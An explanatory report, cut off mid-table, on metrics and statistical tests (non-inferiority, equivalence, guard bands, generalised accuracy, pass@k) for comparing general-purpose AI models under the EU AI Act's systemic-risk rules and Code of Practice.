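# Metrics and statistical tests for comparing general-purpose AI models in regulatory evaluation

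## The comparisons that regulation calls for

Comparative evaluation of AI models means giving two models the same tests to find out whether one is more capable than the other, less safe, or different enough to count as a new model. Several legal rules now depend on the answer. They concern general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most of the rules discussed here come from the European Union's AI Act of 2024, whose Chapter V covers these models. The methods for comparing models come from statistics, measurement institutes and the researchers who build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses.

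Every comparison is between a candidate, the model whose status or safety is in question, and a reference, the model that the candidate has to match, stay below or differ from. The reference is usually a model that a provider or a regulator has already assessed. Under the Act, a provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name.

### High-impact capabilities

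The heaviest duties in Chapter V fall on providers of models with systemic risk. *Article 3* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines systemic risk as a large-scale risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI ...". The definition therefore depends on how a model compares with other models, and it sets no fixed level of skill in biology or hacking above which a model qualifies.

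Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The second is that the Commission decides, on criteria in an annex, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a training run.

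The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe how a provider can try to rebut the presumption. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. When a provider notifies the Commission that its model has crossed the threshold, or will, it may argue in the same filing that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The provider must supply the evidence, which should include achieved or forecast benchmark results. Forecasts matter because the duty to notify can arise before training ends, so the model being compared may be unfinished. The Commission then weighs the scores together with other evidence, including how far the training compute exceeds the threshold. It does not accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the category. Filing the arguments does not suspend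 any of the provider's duties.

Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify which models count as the most advanced, or on which benchmarks a candidate must match them. The European Commission expects the standard to change as capabilities grow and declines to fix it, so a score that places a model among the most advanced one year may not do so the next. The Commission can add benchmarks by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, includes a methodology for deriving a capability measure from a set of existing ones.

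More providers may soon have reason to run this comparison. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety part of the EU's Code of Practice wrote it assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would have the systemic-risk duties. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, and they ask for a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption.

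### The duty to evaluate, and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The article does not specify a protocol. Until a harmonised European standard exists, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

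The July 2025 Code of Practice is voluntary. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

The chapter contains the most explicit model-to-model comparison in the EU rules. A signatory may skip some of the work for a candidate that qualifies as a "similarly safe or safer model" relative to a safe reference model. Appendix 2 applies the rule to each risk separately, so a model may qualify for one risk and fail for another. Every signatory's list includes four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The comparison is between specific versions of the two models, so a provider has to fix which version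 of each it is testing.

A model must meet three conditions to serve as the reference. First, it must have been on the market before the chapter came out, or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report delivered to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Second, the provider must have enough visibility into the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes that providers have this visibility into their own models, but for anyone else's model the provider needs everything a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters. In practice, the reference is therefore likely to be one of the provider's own earlier models. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference's risks are unacceptable.

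The candidate then has to meet all of these conditions:

1. After identifying the risks, the provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario in which the risk could come about, compared with the reference.
2. On relevant, light-weight and at least state-of-the-art benchmarks, covering both general capabilities and those specific to the risk, the candidate's scores are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference's scores.
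3. The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The benchmark condition has two qualifications. Minor increases in capability "may be disregarded" if they bring no material increase in risk, so a candidate can pass with a score slightly above the reference's. But the provider must also allow for uncertainty, such as measurement error or missing information about the reference, "by incorporating a sufficiently wide safety margin", which should make passing harder as the measurements get noisier. The European Commission quantifies neither, and the text leaves whoever runs the test to decide how large a margin to allow and who has to prove what. The word "all" is also stricter than it looks, because even an exact copy of the reference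 would, leaving ties aside, score above it by chance on about half of the benchmarks.

The "light-weight" benchmarks behind a claim of similar safety still seem to have to meet the chapter's full quality standard, because they must follow the measure that incorporates it. The chapter does allow quick, automated evaluations during development that fall short of that standard. On a plain reading, a provider can use these routine checks to support a claim of similar safety only if they met the full standard anyway.

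What a qualifying model escapes is mostly scrutiny from outside the company:

| Duty | What falls away | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | Independent evaluators need not test the model for that risk in the full assessment | Appendix 3.5 |
| Access after release | The provider need not give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards | Measure 3.5 |
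| Regular reporting | No updated Model Report to the AI Office every six months, if the model qualifies for every identified risk | Measure 7.6 |
| Publication | No public summary of the Model Report, and none of the provider's general safety framework if all its models qualify | Measure 10.2 |

The rest of the chapter still applies. The provider must identify and assess the risks, and justify in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office how both the reference and the candidate meet their criteria. If the reference later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. But the provider's own comparison replaces a check by someone else, so it matters how well the provider did it.

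The Code contains another, less detailed exemption of this type. A model is exempt from the chapter's cybersecurity commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model, from any company, whose parameters anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little. The provision does not mention benchmarks or measurement error.

### Rigour as the Code defines it

Appendix 3 requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary of the European Commission's chapter defines these three properties and gives examples of how to demonstrate them.

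*Internal validity* means that results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free of methodological shortcomings that could undermine them. Ways to achieve this include using large enough samples, measuring statistical significance and power (both explained below), keeping test questions out of the training data, repeating the evaluation under varied conditions, reading the model's outputs, and guarding against bias in human labelling.

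*External validity* means that the results are calibrated well enough to serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the evaluation. A provider may show this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from real use and how diverse it is.

*Reproducibility* is the ability to obtain consistent results with the same input data, code, computational techniques and evaluation conditions, so that others can validate or improve on the results. Peer review, replication by third parties, or release of the evaluation data and code to the AI Office may count as evidence.

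The appendix also requires state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning the technical work of getting a model to show its full capability. At a minimum, this effort must match what a relevant misuser could manage and the conditions in which people are expected to use the model. If an evaluator comparing two models puts more effort into eliciting one than the other, part of the measured difference will come from the unequal effort.

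These requirements fall well short of a test protocol. They mention significance and power as examples of what a provider may show, but set no threshold for either. Two competent teams could therefore meet the requirements with quite different sample sizes and reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of models.

### When a modified model counts as new

Developers usually modify a model by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of data), merging it with other models, compressing it or connecting it to new tools. If the original provider makes these changes, the European Commission considers them part of the same model's lifecycle, which begins with the large training run that gives the model its general abilities. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a modified model only if there is "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities,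 or systemic risk".

Under the guidelines' rule of thumb, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. The guidelines use this rule instead of the before-and-after testing that the criterion seems to call for. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for an original with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise. A modifier that exceeds the threshold with a systemic-risk model inherits the presumption of high-impact capabilities. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

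The one-third compute threshold is easy to apply, but it can miss significant changes. A short round of fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals needs far less than a third of its training compute, yet it could change what the model will do for a malicious user. Because the threshold is only indicative, such a change might still count as significant, and comparing the two versions is the natural way to find out.

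Under the Code, the original provider must also update its Model Report when a model's capabilities or tendencies "have changed or will change materially", for instance through further training, new tools or more computing time per answer. If the change is deliberate and the provider plans to release it on the market, the provider must complete the new assessment before the release.

### Enforcement, and rules elsewhere

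The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Another covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients of the safety requests, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen has reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models. The "similarly safe" rule can exempt a provider from external evaluation and from giving evaluators access after release, so a provider that relied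 on the rule might well have to produce its comparison in reply.

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when information requests have not produced enough information, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

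The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out rules for these evaluations. It dates from 20 July and took effect on 10 August. The Commission can obtain access to the model's weights (its learned parameters) and to every level open to the provider's own employees, and it can make the provider switch off logging that would record its tests. The regulation also covers the choice of experts and the procedure for fines. A provider that disputes preliminary findings gets at least 21 days and 50 pages to respond, with supporting evidence in annexes. The regulation does not specify metrics, margins or statistical tests, so the Commission has the means to run a comparison but still has to choose the method case by case. It has a fairly small staff for this work. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office employs 145 people, 38 of them in its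 AI safety team.

The same needs arise outside the EU, in less developed form. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. This raises the before-and-after question, but the law provides no benchmark test to resolve it. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute evaluates advanced models, although it has no regulation to enforce. A closer parallel to the Code's reference-model rule is found in US medical device regulation, where a manufacturer can often bring a device to market by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already sold there legally. Regulators have decades of experience debating what that phrase requires.

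### A benchmark of 100 questions

Such comparisons need only a few statistical ideas, which one small invented example can illustrate. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions on network security, each marked right or wrong. The reference model answers 70 correctly and the candidate 76. Is the candidate more capable?

Each question is an *item*, and one attempt by a model at an item, or at the whole benchmark, is a *run*. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the candidate might score 73 or 78 on a second run. The choice of items is also a matter of chance if the 100 questions stand for a much larger pool of possible questions.

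The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates that results from this kind of chance. For a share *p* of correct answers on *n* independent items, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). On 100 items, it is about 4.6 percentage points for a score of 70% and about 4.3 for the candidate's 76%. Four times as many items would halve these figures.

A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors to each side, which gives the reference model a range of 61% to 79%. The 95% means that if the study were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true value. For the 6-point difference between the models, the standard error is about 6.3 points and the interval runs from about −6 to +18, so the data are consistent with a candidate anywhere from somewhat weaker to much stronger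 than the reference. This calculation treats the two scores as independent. When both models answer the same questions, comparing them item by item usually gives a more precise estimate.

A *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one under a given assumption, here that the two models are equally accurate. In the example it is about 0.34, so equally accurate models would show a gap of 6 points or more, in either direction, about a third of the time. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the models are equal. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, and 0.34 is well above that threshold.

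A decision based on such a test can be wrong in two ways. A *false positive*, or Type I error, occurs when the evaluator declares a difference between models that are equal. The 0.05 threshold limits this to about 5% of comparisons between equal models. A *false negative*, or Type II error, occurs when the evaluator misses a difference that exists. The test's *power* is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. If the candidate's true accuracy were 76% and the reference's 70%, a test would detect the gap only about 16% of the time with 100 questions and about 86% of the time with 1,000.

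If a provider wants to show that its candidate is no more capable than the reference, a false positive creates extra work for the provider, while a false negative wrongly earns it an exemption and is dangerous for the public. A provider that ran the 100-question benchmark, found a p-value of 0.34 and reported "no significant difference" would be describing the calculation accurately, but the same test would miss a real 6-point gap five times out of six.

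## Stating what the comparison has to prove

Before choosing a statistical test, an evaluator has to turn the legal question into a claim about a number. Here that number is *d*, the candidate's true score minus the reference's true score on a dangerous capability, in percentage points. A positive *d* means that the candidate is more dangerous than the reference. A benchmark only estimates *d*, so the evaluator then works out which values of *d* the data rule out.

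Every test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a statement that stands unless the data count strongly against it. The *alternative hypothesis* is the statement that would replace it. The choice of null hypothesis assigns the burden of proof, because it stands when there is too little data to reject it. Someone who wants to show that two models are equally safe therefore cannot use equal safety as the null hypothesis.

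### Four claims and the legal questions they fit

Two of the four tests below use a margin, Δ, the largest difference the decision-maker has agreed in advance to treat as unimportant. The test names come from drug trials, where "inferior" usually means less effective, but here it means less safe.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Claim to prove | Legal question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | *d* = 0 | *d* ≠ 0 | Has a modification changed the model at all? |
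| Superiority | *d* ≤ 0 | *d* > 0 | Is the candidate more capable than the reference? |
| Non-inferiority | *d* ≥ Δ | *d* < Δ | Is the candidate similarly safe or safer? |
| Equivalence | *d* ≤ −Δ or *d* ≥ Δ | −Δ < *d* < Δ | Is a modified model still the same model for practical purposes? |

The difference test is the default in most statistical software, but it fits few of the legal questions well. With enough items, almost any modification will produce a statistically significant difference. Under the Commission's guidelines, though, a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the change is significant in the ordinary sense of large enough to matter. To establish that, a regulator would have to show that *d* lies outside the range from −Δ to +Δ.

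A provider contesting the presumption of high-impact capabilities needs the superiority test in reverse. The null hypothesis is that its model at least matches the most advanced one (*d* ≥ 0), and the provider has to show a shortfall (*d* < 0). A very large test could establish a shortfall of only half a point, and few people would say that such a model falls short of the frontier. Requiring the shortfall to exceed a stated margin would solve this, but neither the Act nor the guidelines give one.

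The Code's "similarly safe or safer" rule naturally reads as a non-inferiority requirement. It is one-sided, since a candidate much less capable of hacking than the reference also qualifies. Because the provider wants the exemption, the null hypothesis is that the candidate is too dangerous to qualify.

Equivalence suits cases where a change in either direction matters. A company that compresses a model, for example, might want to rely on the test results for the original. The standard procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests whether *d* is below +Δ and the other whether it is above −Δ, and the evaluator declares equivalence only if both succeed. The second test does not raise the chance of a false positive, as extra tests usually do, because both must succeed. If the models are not equivalent, *d* lies at or beyond one of the two limits, and the evaluator can wrongly declare equivalence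 only if the test at that limit gives a false positive.

An evaluator can read all of these results off a confidence interval for *d*. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft open for consultation until May 2026, explains how this works for drugs. A new drug is superior if the whole 95% interval lies on the good side of zero, non-inferior if it lies on the good side of the margin, and equivalent if it lies between the two margins. Each claim then has at most a 2.5% chance of being a false positive.

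### What "no significant difference" leaves open

An ordinary difference test assumes that the models perform equally, and noisy data rarely provide enough evidence to reject that assumption. A provider that hopes to report "no significant difference" therefore benefits from using a small benchmark.

To illustrate how strong this incentive is, suppose the margin is 3 points and the estimated difference has a standard error of 2.0 points on 500 items. One candidate's true score is 5 points above the reference, well past the margin, and another's is equal to the reference.

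| Items | Standard error | 5 points above: "no significant difference" | 5 points above: passes non-inferiority | Equal: passes non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 4.0 | 76% | 1.6% | 19% |
| 500 | 2.0 | 29% | 0.4% | 44% |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 91% |

With 125 items, the dangerous candidate passes the ordinary test three times out of four. It almost never passes the non-inferiority test, whatever the sample size. The non-inferiority test also gives a provider with a safe model good reason to pay for more items, because they raise the model's chance of passing from 19% to 91%.

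An estimated difference of zero does not by itself establish non-inferiority. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US drug regulator's guidance on these tests, includes a hypothetical trial in which the new drug and the old one do equally well on average, but the trial fails because the confidence interval extends past the margin.

### The 3-point margin, worked through

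Suppose the candidate is allowed to score at most 3 points above the reference. Both models attempt the same 500 items, and the candidate scores 1.0 point higher, with a standard error of 2.0. The ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.62, so the provider could truthfully report no significant difference.

For the non-inferiority test, the evaluator calculates the one-sided 95% upper bound, which is the largest excess still compatible with the data. It lies 1.645 standard errors above the estimate, at 1.0 + 1.645 × 2.0 = 4.3 points. Since 4.3 is more than 3, the claim fails. The provider had to show that the candidate is safe enough, and the data are too imprecise to do so. This failure does not establish that the candidate is dangerous.

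Now suppose the test has 2,000 items and the difference is again +1.0, but the standard error is 1.0. The upper bound falls to 2.6 and the claim passes. Drug regulators typically use a stricter one-sided error rate of 2.5%, which replaces 1.645 with 1.96. The bound would then be 2.96, and the candidate would pass by 0.04 points.

A candidate can also pass while being measurably more dangerous. If 8,000 items gave a difference of +1.5 with a standard error of 0.5, the ordinary test would show a clear difference (p ≈ 0.003), yet the upper bound would be only 2.3, below the 3-point margin. The FDA guidance includes the same case, where a drug is demonstrably less effective than the old one and still non-inferior. The Code lets providers disregard minor increases in capability that bring no material increase in risk, so passing the candidate is probably the right outcome, but only if 3 points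 is a minor increase.

### Who sets the margin, and on what grounds

Drug regulation has the most developed practice here. When an effective treatment exists for a serious disease, giving patients a placebo is usually unethical, so the developer compares the new drug with the existing one. The FDA uses two margins in these comparisons. M1 is the whole effect of the existing drug over placebo, estimated cautiously from past trials. A new drug that falls short of the old one by that much may have no effect at all. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss of effect, and it cannot exceed M1.

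The clot-dissolving drug reteplase is an example. In pooled trials, the older drug streptokinase cut deaths after a heart attack by 2.6 percentage points compared with placebo. The lower confidence bound was 2.1 points, which became M1. Losing up to half of this benefit was judged clinically acceptable for a new drug, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in mortality of 1.05 points over streptokinase, and the FDA approved the drug.

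The choice to preserve half of the effect is harder to defend than the 2.1. The FDA describes M2 as a matter of clinical judgment and admits that practicality influences it, since preserving more than half would make many heart-disease trials impossibly large. EFSPI, the European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, complained that the 2010 draft created an "uncomfortable need for the subjective" choice of how much effect to preserve. It proposed that ruling out M1 should be enough, but the FDA kept both margins.

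The European Medicines Agency is stricter about letting practicality determine the margin. Its draft says that if no trial of feasible size can rule out a difference that matters, picking whatever margin the trial can achieve is bad practice. The developer should instead acknowledge that it cannot prove the claim to the expected standard. An AI provider with a 200-item benchmark may be similarly tempted to choose a margin that 200 items can support.

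A margin must also be defined as either an absolute difference or a ratio. A three-point rise is modest from 70% to 73%, but from 1% to 4% it quadruples the rate. The FDA gives an example of four hypothetical studies in which a drug always cuts the failure rate by a quarter, but the absolute reduction ranges from 5 to 20 points depending on how ill the patients are. A 20-point margin taken from the sickest group would be meaningless in the healthiest, where the drug's whole effect is 5 points. For rare events, a ratio may therefore be the better choice.

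The analogy with medicines is weakest at M1. Drug regulators can base the margin on a measured benefit, such as lives saved compared with placebo. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much harm three extra points on a hacking benchmark would cause, so an AI margin depends entirely on the kind of judgment used to set M2. The FDA guidance also explicitly excludes safety evaluation. The European Medicines Agency covers "non-inferior safety", for which the margin should reflect an acceptable increase in risk. But that risk is of adverse reactions, which a trial can count, whereas a benchmark score is only a proxy for harm.

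Some of the agency's advice can still be adapted to AI. It suggests looking at past cases in which experts judged a difference of a given size to be irrelevant, and consulting specialists where evidence is sparse. The past cases could be pairs of released models that evaluators considered equally risky, together with their scores. The specialists could estimate how large an increase would let an attacker complete a step they previously could not. Both methods are imprecise, but they are better than deriving the margin from the noise in the benchmark.

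Small margins can also add up. If each new model may exceed the previous one by 3 points, the fifth in the chain could be 12 points above the first even though every model passed its comparison. Drug statisticians call this biocreep. The European Commission's chapter partly reduces this risk by requiring that any reference model released after the chapter has completed the full risk assessment. A model that skipped external evaluation as "similarly safe" presumably has not completed it, although the text does not state this explicitly. A provider could avoid biocreep by comparing each new model with the same fully assessed reference.

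### When a poor test makes two models look alike

Errors in running a test make real differences harder to detect, which mostly hurts a tester trying to show a difference but helps one trying to show non-inferiority or equivalence. Drug regulators therefore require *assay sensitivity*, the ability of a trial to detect a difference if there is one. The FDA has recognised in its regulations since 1985 that similar results can mean "either that both drugs were effective or that neither was effective".

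The AI equivalent is two models that both score 5% because the testing software cut off their answers, or both score 98% because the questions were too easy. In either case, the confidence interval for the difference between their scores will be narrow and close to zero, and the claim will pass.

An AI evaluator can check whether a benchmark is able to detect a difference by adding a third model that is known to be clearly more capable than the reference. If the benchmark cannot distinguish that model from the reference, its failure to distinguish the candidate from the reference is very weak evidence that the two are similarly capable. The European Medicines Agency considers the equivalent design for drugs, a three-arm trial with the new drug, the old drug and a placebo, scientifically ideal but often hard to justify ethically, an obstacle that AI evaluators don't face.

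### Guard bands and the division of risk

Engineers face a similar problem when they use an imperfect instrument to check whether a product meets a limit. Their standard guide is JCGM 106, written by a joint committee of international measurement bodies and reproduced in OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). JCGM 106 calls the limit on the true value the *tolerance limit*.

*Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the laboratory accreditation association ILAC, explains how to apply this when the true value is uncertain. A *decision rule* specifies how the uncertainty affects the verdict. The laboratory compares its measurement with an *acceptance limit*, which may differ from the tolerance limit. The gap between the two limits is the *guard band*. Its width scales with the measurement uncertainty, according to the *guard band* entry in IUPAC's chemistry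 glossary.

Any such rule sets the balance between two risks. The ISO/IEC (2012) edition of JCGM 106 defines the consumer's risk as the risk of accepting an item that breaks the limit, and the producer's risk as the risk of rejecting one that meets it. For AI models, the public is the consumer and the provider is the producer. The next table applies three rules to the 500-item test, with a tolerance limit of 3 points and a guard band of 1.645 standard errors, or 3.3 points.

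| Decision rule | Highest observed difference that passes | Chance of rejecting an equal model | Chance of accepting a model 5 points above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance (no guard band) | +3.0 | 7% | 16% |
| Guarded acceptance (band below the limit) | −0.3 | 56% | 0.4% |
| Guarded rejection (band above the limit) | +6.3 | under 0.1% | 74% |

Guarded acceptance with this band is equivalent to the non-inferiority test. The observed difference of +1.0 fails the first because it is above −0.3, and fails the second because its upper bound of 4.3 is above 3. ILAC notes that simple acceptance is also called "shared risk", since an item measured exactly at the limit may have a 50% chance of being outside it.

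Guarded rejection protects the party under test. In ILAC's examples, anti-doping laboratories add a guard band to the permitted threshold before they report a violation, and police need to be highly confident that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket. In both cases, a mistake would punish an innocent person. By the same reasoning, if the Commission wants to fine a provider because its model exceeds a limit, the Commission should have to prove the excess. Guarded acceptance is better suited to a provider's request for an exemption, where the provider should have the burden of proof. The evidence on the same pair of models could then be too weak to justify either the exemption or the fine.

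The European Commission requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, which points towards guarded acceptance. On the most coherent reading, the minor increase that providers may disregard is the tolerance, and the safety margin is the guard band. The risk is that a provider might misread the Code's phrase "within a negligible margin of error" to mean that any excess inside the error bar is acceptable. That would be a form of guarded rejection, under which a noisier benchmark makes it easier to pass.

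According to ILAC, whoever receives the laboratory's verdict specifies the decision rule and takes the risk of a wrong decision. The two parties should agree on the rule before any measurement, because the same result can pass with a narrow guard band and fail with a wide one. Under the Code, by contrast, the provider runs the comparison and also chooses the tolerance and the guard band, since the text gives no figures for them. The public carries most of the risk of a false acceptance. The AI Office is better placed to set these values, or at least to publish defaults.

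The AI Office could borrow two other tools from measurement bodies, the first of which is a cap on uncertainty. An international standard for meters that measure liquids such as fuel requires the uncertainty of the test to be less than a fifth of the largest error allowed for the meter. ILAC uses an uncertainty of roughly two standard errors, so the same cap on a 3-point margin would require a standard error below 0.3 points, which in this example takes more than 22,000 items. Few AI benchmarks are that large, but a looser cap would still prevent providers from basing claims on very small tests.

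The other is a verdict with more than two outcomes. With a guard band on each side of the limit, a result can be a pass, a conditional pass, a conditional fail or a fail. The +1.0 on 500 items would be a conditional pass, which a regulator could treat as a reason to require a larger test.

### This benchmark, or all questions like it

The size of the error bar also depends on what the score is meant to represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's expected score on exactly the items in the benchmark, and *generalised accuracy* is its expected score on all potential items similar to those.

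Suppose two models give the same answer every time they see a question, and one gets 72 of 100 items right while the other gets 70. The first model is better by exactly 2 points on those 100 items, with no uncertainty, but either model might be ahead on the thousands of similar questions that the benchmark could have included. An estimate of benchmark accuracy has to allow only for variation between runs, while an estimate of generalised accuracy also has to allow for the choice of items. Running the same items again does not reduce the uncertainty from that choice.

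The choice between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy can decide a legal claim. In the 500-item example, suppose run-to-run variation contributes 1.2 points to the standard error and the selection of items contributes 1.6, which combine as squares (1.2² + 1.6² = 2.0²). Running every item nine times cuts the run-to-run part to 0.4 and leaves the item part unchanged. If the average difference stays at +1.0, the upper bound is 1.7 points for benchmark accuracy, which passes, and 3.7 points for generalised accuracy, which fails.

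NIST tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report* announcement notes that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. It also warns that evaluators often report a single accuracy figure without explaining which they mean. The usual formula, which divides the spread of the item scores by the square root of their number, gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. NIST also offers a more complex statistical model that can narrow the intervals for generalised accuracy but requires extra assumptions.

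Generalised accuracy is a better target than benchmark accuracy for a claim of similar safety. The Code's condition literally concerns scores on the benchmarks themselves, but its purpose is to compare risks, and attackers will not limit themselves to the questions on a test. Benchmark accuracy would suit a narrower rule, such as one in which the Commission named a fixed set of items and a pass mark.

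The calculation of generalised accuracy treats the items as a random sample from a wider population, but benchmark authors rarely draw items that way. They write what they can, keep what seems hard enough and leave gaps in coverage, so the interval probably understates the uncertainty about the wider population.

### What to settle before seeing any data

Each of these choices gives an evaluator a way to reach the result they want, if they can make the choice after seeing the scores. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting or changing a margin afterwards, because it is hard to show convincingly that the data did not influence the decision. It also rarely accepts turning a failed superiority trial into a non-inferiority trial. A plan for comparing two AI models should therefore fix at least the following:

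1. The exact versions of the candidate and the reference, and the conditions under which both will run.
2. The benchmarks, the score that counts on each, and whether the claim concerns those items or a wider population.
3. The null hypothesis, the party that has to disprove it, and the rule for combining results from several benchmarks.
4. The margin, its scale (points or a ratio), and the reasons for it.
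5. The error rate and the method for calculating the confidence interval.
6. The number of items and runs, and the conditions for stopping or adding more.
7. The treatment of crashes, time-outs, refusals and missing answers.
8. The check that the test can detect a difference, including any third model.

The number of items should come from a power calculation. With the 3-point margin and a 5% error rate, the provider needs about 1,400 items for an 80% chance of passing if the two models are equal. If the candidate is truly 1 point above the reference, the provider needs about 3,100. Halving the margin to 1.5 points would quadruple the number of items needed when the models are equal.

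Moving from 500 items to 2,000 because the first test failed would be a second attempt, so the error rate has to account for both attempts. A candidate exactly at the margin has a 5% chance of passing one test, but almost a 10% chance of passing at least one of two independent tests. A provider that wants the option of extending the test can plan for it by setting a stricter error rate at each stage.

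Evaluators need to set a rule for missing answers in advance because the convenient treatment often makes the models look more alike. If the software crashes at random on a tenth of the items and the evaluator marks both models wrong on those, a true difference of 5 points shrinks to 4.5. Dropping those items would preserve the difference. But if one model crashes more often on the hardest tasks, dropping the crashed items could hide the capability being compared.

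Drug developers write choices like these into a trial protocol before they enrol the first patient. An AI provider could do the same by sending a dated plan to the AI Office or an outside evaluator before testing either model.

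## Scores for a single capability

The difference *d* depends on which score the evaluator uses, and two reasonable scores can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

### Accuracy, guessing and partial credit

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items a model gets right. On multiple-choice tests it includes lucky guesses, so a model that guesses at random among four options scores about 25%. The usual correction is to divide the number of wrong answers by *m* − 1, where *m* is the number of options, and subtract the result from the number of right answers. A model with 70 right and 30 wrong answers on four-option questions gets 70 − 30/3 = 60.

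If both models answer every question, the correction leaves their order unchanged but widens the gap between them by a third, so a raw gap of 6 points becomes 8. The standard error also grows by a third, so an evaluator who set a 3-point margin on raw scores has to widen it to 4. The order can change when a model leaves questions blank. Suppose one model gets 60 right and declines the other 40, while another gets 65 right and 35 wrong. The second leads on raw accuracy, but the correction cuts its score to 53 and leaves the first at 60.

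On longer tasks, evaluators must decide whether to give partial credit. If one model gets 70% of the way through every task and another finishes half of them and never starts the rest, the first scores higher on average progress (70% to 50%) but lower on finished tasks (0% to 50%). For misuse, finished tasks are usually the better measure, since a mostly complete exploit may be of no use to an attacker. Partial credit is more informative when both models finish almost nothing. The results reported for APPS, a set of programming problems, included both the share of problems solved and the share of automatic checks that a program passed. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) avoids this more lenient measure and states that APPS included it only because early models solved too few problems for a stable score.

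Evaluators often use a threshold to convert partial scores into passes and failures, and the choice of threshold can also affect the ranking. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents (language models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps), counts a score of 0.75 or more as a pass. It also reports how the ranking changes at other thresholds, using Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair. The correlation was at least 0.89 for thresholds between 0.70 and 0.80 but fell to 0.74 at a threshold of 0.90, which means that, ignoring ties, about one pair of models in eight switched order.

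### One success in *k* attempts, or all *k*

Language models can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so the number of attempts matters. Two scores account for this. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at an item succeeds, averaged over the items, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* succeed.

Suppose model A always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while model B solves every task 40% of the time.

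| Attempts (*k*) | A: at least one success | B: at least one success | A: all succeed | B: all succeed |
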